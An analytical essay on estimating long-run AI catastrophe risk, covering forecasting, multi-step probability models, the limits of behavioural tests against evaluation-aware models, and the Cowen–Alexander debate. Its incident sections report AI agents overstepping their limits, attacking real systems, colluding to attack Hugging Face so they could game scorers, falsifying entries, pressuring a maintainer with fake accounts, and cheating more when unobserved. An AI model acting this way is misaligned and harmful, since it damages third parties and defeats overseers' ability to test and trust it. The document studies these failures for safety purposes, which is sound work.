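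Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to answer around a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score with logarithmic scoring, and around a trillion with Brier scoring. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates small risks.

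Their footnote gives the reasoning but keeps only the powers of ε, which stands for G's floor of 0.01. The full calculation needs two quantities. One is *D*, the average amount per question by which F beats G. The other is *V*, the variance of the difference between their scores on a single question, which measures how much luck obscures F's advantage. A 95% chance requires the average advantage to be 1.645 times its standard error, so the number of questions is

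*N* = 1.645² × *V* / *D*².

F and G differ only when the true probability *p* is below ε. Averaging F's advantage over those cases gives *D* = ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε³/3 for the Brier score. If F and G answer different questions, *V* is the sum of their variances, about 0.5 for the logarithmic score and 0.078 for the Brier score. In that case, the footnote's order of magnitude is right for the Brier score, but its figure for the logarithmic score is about 20 times too low.

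However, both can answer the same questions. They then get identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, so the luck on those questions cancels out. This leaves only the variance of the difference in scores on the rare events, which is approximately ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage, *D* | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
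| *V* with different questions | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Questions needed | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
| *V* with the same questions | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
| Questions needed | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |

The number of questions needed falls from billions or trillions to roughly 100,000 under either score. A person who answered ten a day would still need 27 years. But only about 1,000 of those questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest don't help tell F from G. An organiser who asked only about rare events would therefore need about 1,000 questions, and even fewer if the events were nearly impossible. Suppose G gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right, there would be only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of that result.

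So it is possible to catch a forecaster who exaggerates small risks, at least when the exaggeration starts at 1%. The number of questions needed grows as 1/ε², so exposing a forecaster who never goes below 0.01% would take about a billion ordinary questions. This does not affect the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A thousand questions about floods, coups and bank failures would show how well someone judges rare events of those kinds, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to superintelligent machines. Similarly, a perfect record on elections would not make a forecast of an alien landing credible.

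Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another does not solve this problem. The method worked well in some practical settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, where more effort could bring people closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort helps much in forecasting extinction from AI. They also warn that participants in a future tournament could simply start from the medians published after the first one, which would bring the forecasts closer together without anyone having learned anything.

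### Breaking the question into steps

Another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to divide it into steps and estimate each one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for a catastrophe in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and people permanently lose control. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

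| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans and understands what power is good for | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
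| Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. Leaving out the first gives about 7.9%, which is the risk if the first premise is true. A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith about when such AI will arrive can therefore change the first probability and keep the other five.

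The breakdown also shows how much Carlsmith doubts each premise, so someone who disagrees with the total can find which premise they would score differently. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause, falls far short of the loss of all human power. He gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he hopes smaller accidents will have warned people in time.

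Carlsmith admitted that the total is unstable. Low but reasonable inputs gave about 1% and high ones about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. By May 2022 it had risen above 10%. Carlsmith also pointed out that these questions came up mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about them.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can mislead. titotal recalls that in 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and the likely mistake was to treat the stages as more independent than they were, since a candidate who survived the early stages was more likely to survive the later ones. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which avoids this error if the person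 giving them really imagines that the earlier premises have come true, but that is hard to do. People also hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so each additional premise tends to lower the result. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but this was a weak test because he had already done so much work on the six-premise version.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, which first appeared in a journal in 2025, start from the ways in which humanity might survive. They identify four:

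- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the danger is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the previous ones have failed. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance of success gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each the danger is 0.01%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. Disagreements that look moderate for each story produce estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

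Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the danger is probably at least 5%. Suppose a person gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance. To put the danger below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if both plateaus fail. The arithmetic is right, but 75% is not an extreme level of confidence. Whether it is too high depends on the reasons for expecting alignment and oversight to fail, which the calculation does not provide.

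Their main reason is the length of time involved. They ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, while Carlsmith stopped at 2070 and the tournament at 2100. Small risks add up over such a long period. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that even nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. A figure from their framework and one from the tournament are therefore estimates of different things, and the gap between them does not measure how far the people behind them disagree.

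Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions that the framework leaves open. The best means of overseeing powerful AI may well be other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of the promising methods of oversight depend on aligned AI, the chance that oversight succeeds once alignment has failed drops from 50% to 25%. The danger then rises from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one such way, with a 50% chance of success, halves the original figure to about 3.1%, and adding four cuts it to 0.4%. Grossi sees no sensible basis for choosing between these figures, because nobody can say how many unknown ways there are.

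The steps can also affect one another in ways that simply multiplying their probabilities does not capture. In one of Grossi's scenarios, an accident alarms the public, governments cut off research, and somebody builds powerful AI anyway. By then the methods for controlling it are out of date, so the attempted ban has made oversight less likely to succeed.

### Averages that hide disagreement

All these calculations use one number for each step, although people disagree widely about every step. Bates (2022) argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that this makes the danger look larger than it probably is. Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people interested in AI risk for six probabilities modelled on Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave a danger of 18.7%. Bates then used a computer to construct 5,000 artificial forecasts, picking one respondent's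 answer at random for each step, and summarised the results as 1.6%.

An example with three steps shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that for each step half of the experts say 90% and the other half say 10%. The average for each step is 50%, and the product of the averages is 12.5%. Picking one answer at random for each step gives eight equally likely combinations:

| Answers picked | Number of combinations | Danger |
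|---|---|---|
| Three high | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two high, one low | 3 | 8.1% |
| One high, two low | 3 | 0.9% |
| Three low | 1 | 0.1% |

In seven of the eight combinations the danger is below 10%, because one low number makes the whole product small, however high the others are. Bates found the same pattern in the survey. The danger is below 3% in about half of the artificial forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

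The ordinary average of the eight results is still 12.5%. When a computer picks the answers independently, the average of the products always equals the product of the averages, however much people disagree. Bates got a much lower figure by using a different kind of average, the geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root. In the example, the geometric mean is 2.7%, or 3.2% if one applies it to the odds, as Bates did.

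Which of these averages to use depends on what the number is for. If the eight combinations are equally likely ways the world might be, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5%, and this is the value of *p* to use when comparing a loss with the cost of preventing it. The geometric mean is useful for combining several forecasters' opinions into one prediction, and some statisticians of forecasting recommend it for that because it has done well on past questions. However, a single answer very close to zero can greatly lower the result, and Bates had to change every answer of 0% to 1% before the calculation would work.

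Picking answers at random also breaks any connection between one person's answers. Somebody who thinks alignment is hard may also think that a misaligned system would be hard to contain, but the artificial forecasts separate the two opinions. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to such connections. Keeping each respondent's six answers together gives an ordinary average of about 17% and a geometric mean of about 2.3%.

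The claim that the danger is really 1.6% is therefore weak, but Bates had a better point about research. An average of 12.5% may be a level of danger that nobody expects, since in the example the danger is either well below that or far above it. Finding the right answer for just one step would change the estimate to 2.5% or 22.5%. In Bates's survey, the most informative step was whether an AI that had gained some power could go on to disempower all of humanity. Self-described experts also differed most from the other respondents on this step, putting the probability at 76%, against 57% for the whole sample.

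### What an unreliable number can still do

Forecasters who defend these estimates usually accept that they are rough. They argue that refusing to give numbers is worse, because people then have to describe the danger in words, which are vaguer. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they associated with common phrases for likelihood, their answers varied widely. Someone who calls the danger "negligible" might mean 1% or one in a billion.

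Numbers also make it possible to check whether a person's opinions are consistent. Suppose somebody puts the danger at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the danger to one in a thousand if it happened. These answers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a danger of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which alone is ten times their original total. Another person might put the danger at 10%, think the attack 80% likely, and expect to move only to 10.2% if it happened. Someone who knew these figures could predict that the attack would greatly change the first person's estimate and barely change the second's.

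Defenders also point out that forecasts of unusual events can be informative. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate jumped to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article ruling out an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, wars are common, and the forecasters could follow troop movements from week to week. Their success supports giving probabilities to events that have never happened in quite the same form, but it does little to show that anyone can do so for the first event of its kind.

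Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that probabilities are even a good way to communicate risk. They cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think that is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They consider forecasts of AI milestones useful, because milestones occur often enough to test forecasters' skill, but only if the milestone is meaningful. In 2024 Metaculus users put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it unimportant, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

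In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how engineers in fields such as nuclear power write out each sequence of events that could lead from a fault to a disaster and estimate how likely each sequence is. According to the paper, such modelling is still at an early stage for AI. Most published work measures what a system can do, which is only one input to an estimate of harm, and the more detailed studies usually cover one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Better models could improve the estimates for particular steps, but they would not remove Grossi's problem of possibilities that nobody has listed.

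For some decisions the existing estimates may already be good enough. The experts' and superforecasters' medians from the tournament both exceed 0.1%, the threshold for a precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss. For one that costs a hundredth, the threshold is 1%, which lies between the two medians, so the decision depends on which group's estimate is used. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject both calculations, because they think even the superforecasters' median could be a vast overestimate.

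A figure for the danger is also hard to use unless people know which precautions it is based on. An astronomer can work out how often large asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a product that people will buy. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the probability of destruction under each safety strategy may matter more for decisions than a single overall figure. For example, someone who puts the danger at 2% because they expect governments to regulate AI strictly cannot cite that figure as a reason not to regulate it.

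## What tests and incidents reveal about AI systems

Estimates of the long-run danger rest partly on guesses about how AI systems will behave. Developers and outside evaluators can now replace some of those guesses with observations, by testing existing models on thousands of tasks and investigating cases where a model misbehaved. But to estimate the long-run danger from these observations, people must still infer how models will behave outside the tests and how later, more capable models will behave.

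### Why a passed test leaves the question open

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what an evaluator can conclude when a model passes. He treats alignment as a hidden property, which consists of how the model would act in every possible situation, including all those that nobody tries. The evaluator sees only a finite number of exchanges. In his notation, a hypothesis θ about the model's alignment fixes the probability

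π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*)

that the model takes action *a* after a history of exchanges *h*, when it has picked up a signal *z*. The signal can be anything that tends to differ between tests and real use, such as the format of a question. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal of this kind. It need not understand what a test is or intend to deceive anyone, since a model that has merely become used to the format of test questions also qualifies.

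Santos-Grueiro then makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour can depend on the signal.
3. Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others.

So no test of this kind can distinguish those two models. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses. The inputs follow the same protocol for both models, and the responses have the same probabilities by assumption, so both models are equally likely to produce any given transcript. A pass therefore shows only that a model belongs to a class of models that behave alike under test. That class may include both models that are aligned everywhere and models that misbehave as soon as the test is over.

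The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that two such models exist. A finite test would leave some doubt even about a model that could not detect testing, but ordinary statistics could then put a limit on that doubt. If testers drew 3,000 situations at random from real use and the model handled all of them well, they could be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times. This calculation does not hold for a model that recognises tests, because its behaviour under test is not a fair sample of its behaviour in real use. Running more tests of the same recognisable kind would not fix this.

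A simulation in the paper illustrates this. A program has to cross a ten-by-ten board without falling into lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in layouts representing real use. One program is designed to avoid the lava in every layout. Another takes the safe route where it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut where it does not. Santos-Grueiro ran each program 100,000 times in both settings. In the test layouts, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In the real-use layouts, the cautious program failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. Because he designed the programs to behave this way, the figures illustrate the theorem but are not evidence about language models. He also trained a small language model, using harmless outputs, to show that ordinary training can make a model's behaviour depend on whether it is being evaluated.

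More realistic tests reduce the problem. Let *I* be the amount of information that a model's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test or in real use, and let *V* be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action. Santos-Grueiro derives the limit

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If the two settings look exactly alike, *I* is zero and the model must behave the same in both, but even small clues that distinguish them matter. The maximum value of *I* is about 0.69 in natural units. At 0.005, less than 1% of that maximum, the formula still allows a difference of 10 percentage points, and a disastrous action could be far rarer than that.

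Santos-Grueiro considers testing indispensable for measuring abilities and finding faults, and he does not claim that a model that passes is probably deceptive. Benchmarks correctly measure performance within the range they cover, but it is a mistake to extend their results to everything else the model might do. Like Rice's theorem, his result rules out a kind of guarantee but does not change how likely danger is.

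### How much a pass or a failure should change an estimate

Evaluators who cannot identify a model's alignment for certain can still revise a probability. Suppose that before a test somebody gives a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, that a misaligned model would pass 95% of the time, and that an aligned one would always pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is

P(misaligned | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.095 / 0.995 ≈ 9.5%.

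The pass has hardly changed the estimate, because nearly every model would have passed. A failure would raise it to 100%, since by assumption only misaligned models fail. Real tests are not that clean. Aligned models may fail because they misread an instruction or because the test has a fault, and the value of a failure depends heavily on how often that happens:

| How often an aligned model fails | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Probability of misalignment after a failure |
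|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.5% | 100% |
| 0.1% of the time | 9.6% | 85% |
| 1% of the time | 9.6% | 36% |
| 5% of the time | 10% | 10% |

In the last row the test is worthless, because aligned and misaligned models fail equally often.

Many weak tests can add up to strong evidence if their results are independent. Suppose a model has an estimated 10% chance of being misaligned, a misaligned model would pass each test 95% of the time, and an aligned model would always pass. Fifty independent passes in a row would then lower the estimate to under 1%. But if a misaligned model passes because it recognises the tests, it will tend to pass all of them, and the 49 passes after the first add little evidence. The estimate also depends heavily on how often a misaligned model would pass, which nobody knows. If that rate were 20% instead of 95%, a single pass would lower the estimate to about 2%.

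An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, taking actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

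One possible excuse is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated copies of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, which confusion alone does not explain. The researchers found similar but less pronounced behaviour in other companies' models, and they recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

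Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but it is unclear how reassuring that is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at noticing when they are being tested. Either change would produce the same good test results, an ambiguity Santos-Grueiro describes.

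### Models that recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report*, a February 2026 assessment by more than 100 experts, said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Anthropic has since published figures for its own models, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes and criticises. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity to examine the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos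 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, which are all earlier models.

cheema's main objection is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did. A choice shaped by awareness could be a better one, a worse one or just a different one. The 43% is therefore a reason to trust the audit less, but it does not tell anyone how much to correct the results.

In a small outside experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator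 who announced the test would have seen only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, chosen because it seemed the most revealing, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

The same post reports that on a broader benchmark still under development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. At first, peralice took Fable's remaining cases for mistakes by the automated grader, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded innocent. A closer look showed that the descriptions did not match the code.

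### Reading the reasoning and the internals

If tests before release cannot establish how a model will behave, developers can monitor it during use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. This would catch misbehaviour that appeared only outside tests, but it works only as long as the reasoning is informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

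*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less a monitor can learn from its written reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported a similar loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted from aiming mainly for a complete account of how a network works to research that can help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. That research includes monitoring a model's internal activity directly and finding out why a model misbehaved.

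Evidence from inside a model could in principle distinguish models that no behavioural test can. Two models may give identical answers but compute them differently, and Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not apply to an evaluator who can see the difference. Anthropic's audit is an early example of using such evidence, since it looks for signs of evaluation awareness that may not appear in what a model writes.

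Current methods, however, are far from a guarantee. Evaluators have to know which internal patterns accompany misbehaviour, and Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that any pattern corresponds to dependable alignment rather than a habit that holds only under test. Researchers also record the internals on a finite set of inputs, so they have to extrapolate to the rest. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models towards more practical problems, a year before Anthropic's team made a similar change.

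### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI allowed two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. The three investigators set out their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

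OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some agents assigned tasks to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

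Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was to get passing scores on impossible tasks. Early reports, such as one by The Decoder, had said that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Roughly 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into by the route the task requires. Agents given these programs looked for another way to pass, and hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show how the automated scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part.

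The incident is evidence for part of the argument that Kovarik and colleagues analyse, in which an AI does great damage while pursuing a goal that is only slightly wrong. The agents attacked Hugging Face only to improve their scores on a test. The incident also bears on the impossibility theorems, whose practical importance depends on whether AI systems work against the people who check them. Some of these agents tried to mislead their checkers. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries, though the ones they found were small trials and easy to spot. Where the agents explained the purpose, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

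The attack is weaker evidence about whether AI would try to take power from humanity. The agents were working towards a passing score, and they targeted Hugging Face less as many runs ended and the attack produced little that helped with the scorer. The damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The combination of impossible tasks, large budgets and thousands of simultaneous agents was also unusually likely to provoke this behaviour. A sceptic can reasonably treat the episode as a badly designed experiment, but a pessimist can reply that companies will keep giving agents difficult goals and large budgets, and that the next group may be more capable.

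The investigation could not decide between them, because OpenAI's terms left out the questions that matter most for the long run. These were whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not run the main model again, which might have shown how it acted under different conditions. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

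Nobody appears to have used interpretability tools to examine the prototype either. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of interpretability in the investigators' report or OpenAI's. He takes this as a sign that nobody tried the method, not that it failed, but adds that the tools are still immature for such long and complicated episodes.

Much of the blame lies with people. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). Henry quotes the company as saying that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, a fairly ordinary precaution could have stopped the attack, which is more encouraging about the technology than about the company's care. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research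 environment more than two months earlier, and that the company called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

### How common such incidents are

Before the attack, METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking evaluations. The models wrongly believed, based on their instructions, that they had no internet connection. To establish how often its models do such things, Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

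The rate of four in 481 million doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves when it can, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. In addition, Claude closely reviewed only the 9.2 million that an automated filter passed on. Mythos 5 had internet access in AISI's exercise and overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, but that rate applies only to one model in one unusual setting.

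Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers usually see a model too late, often receiving only the final version shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which has a stake in the matter because it tests models for AI companies, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. This would improve the evidence about systems that companies use internally, including prototypes they never release.

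### Present abilities and future behaviour

Tests are much better at showing what a model can do than whether it is aligned. If a model breaks into the simulated network in an exercise like AISI's and retrieves the protected data, it can do so under those conditions, whatever its motives and whether or not it recognised the test. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the model might have held back, or might succeed with better instructions or more time. Success on a simulated network doesn't show how the model would fare against a real company with staff defending it, although the attack on Hugging Face showed this for one company.

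The long-run danger comes mostly from systems that do not exist yet, but testers can study only existing ones. To predict how future systems will behave, they have to assume that behaviour will change gradually and in a known direction. peralice's experiment gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Four days before the post about Fable 5.2, peralice published another on how models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test. The next version of the same model already behaved differently.

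Evaluators cannot give a model a real opportunity to take control of the world, only a simulated one. A model able to seize such an opportunity may well be able to tell the simulation from the real thing, and its good behaviour in the simulation would then be poor evidence of what it would do with real power. Present testing methods therefore cannot determine whether a future system will be catastrophic.

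Some smaller questions can already be answered well enough to act on. AISI routinely gave models internet access in its hacking tests, but stopped after the incident with Mythos 5. It could see that the practice was unsafe without knowing whether Mythos 5 was misaligned in general or what its successors would be like.

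## What follows if the danger is unsettled

Proof, forecasting and testing do not settle how dangerous AI will be in the long run, but governments and companies must still decide what to do. Some people treat the lack of an answer as a reason to go ahead, and others as a reason for caution. They disagree mainly about what would happen if nobody built advanced AI, and about which side has to prove its case.

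### The case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for going ahead with AI in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He thinks most living Americans have known only an unusual period in which their country dominated much of the world and technology did not change radically. In his view, AI is about to change technology radically, and the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance.

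Cowen compares AI with the printing press. Nobody at the time foresaw its effects, which included the scientific and industrial revolutions but also the spread of writings by Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks that anyone replaying history would still choose the printing press. He argues that people are no better at predicting the long-term effects of AI, so the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusts the way people argue themselves into expecting catastrophe. It is easier to describe destruction than to picture how a complicated future would work, so people who speculate for long enough tend to become pessimists.

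He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that "ongoing stasis" is not an option because the calm period is ending anyway, so people should at least get something in return. He expects AI to make intelligence widely available, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance. He fears that China will take the lead if the United States waits, and he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation.

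Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some of it, but he disagrees with people who want to hold AI back. In an interview summarized in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that they need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power to address an uncertain risk.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, so he too thinks humanity will probably survive, but he objects to the reasoning. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, he argues, nobody would be reassured by being unable to predict what it would do.

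Alexander considers three ways to make Cowen's argument valid. In one, Cowen may mean that things rarely wipe out humanity, so the danger is low until somebody shows otherwise. But this depends on which past events AI is compared with. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander counters that about a dozen times, an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. He does not endorse either figure.

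Cowen may instead mean that extinction deserves only a small probability because it is one of many possible outcomes. By that reasoning, the starship would seem less dangerous each time someone thought of another thing the aliens might want, such as uranium, converts or a home on Venus. Finally, he may mean that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some people treated the lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as evidence that it did not happen.

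Alexander adds that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same weakness as counting outcomes. "AI kills everyone" gets 50% if the only alternative is "AI does not kill everyone", but a third if the alternatives are that AI leaves people better off or worse off. Alexander does not use the rule to reach his own 33%, and it would not help anyone else estimate the danger.

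The starship example refutes Cowen's suggestion that extinction should not impress anyone because it is one remote possibility among many. It doesn't answer his point about stasis, which Alexander leaves out when he quotes the post. The starship comes whatever people do, but AI comes only if people build it, and Cowen is asking whether to keep building it. A closer comparison would be a ship that comes only if somebody invites it, that might bring cures for diseases, and that a rival country may invite anyway. To decide whether to invite it, people would have to judge how likely the aliens are to be hostile, what they might bring and what the rival will do. Alexander is right that "we have no idea" doesn't answer any of these questions, but someone who had answered them could still agree with Cowen.

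Cowen's point about stasis is also incomplete, because even if the old stability is over, people can still choose how fast to develop AI and how much to test it first.

Cowen also applies his agnosticism selectively. He says that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology, but he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that it may prolong American dominance. He could reply that past technologies have mostly been worth having. That would be an argument from a reference class, and the record is biased because people can only observe a history in which no invention has killed everyone.

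### How large a harm lowers the bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This follows from the rule that a precaution is worth taking when *p* > *C* / *L*, since a larger loss *L* lowers the threshold. Price wanted a slogan for the principle because he thought well-qualified people kept overlooking it. His main example is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

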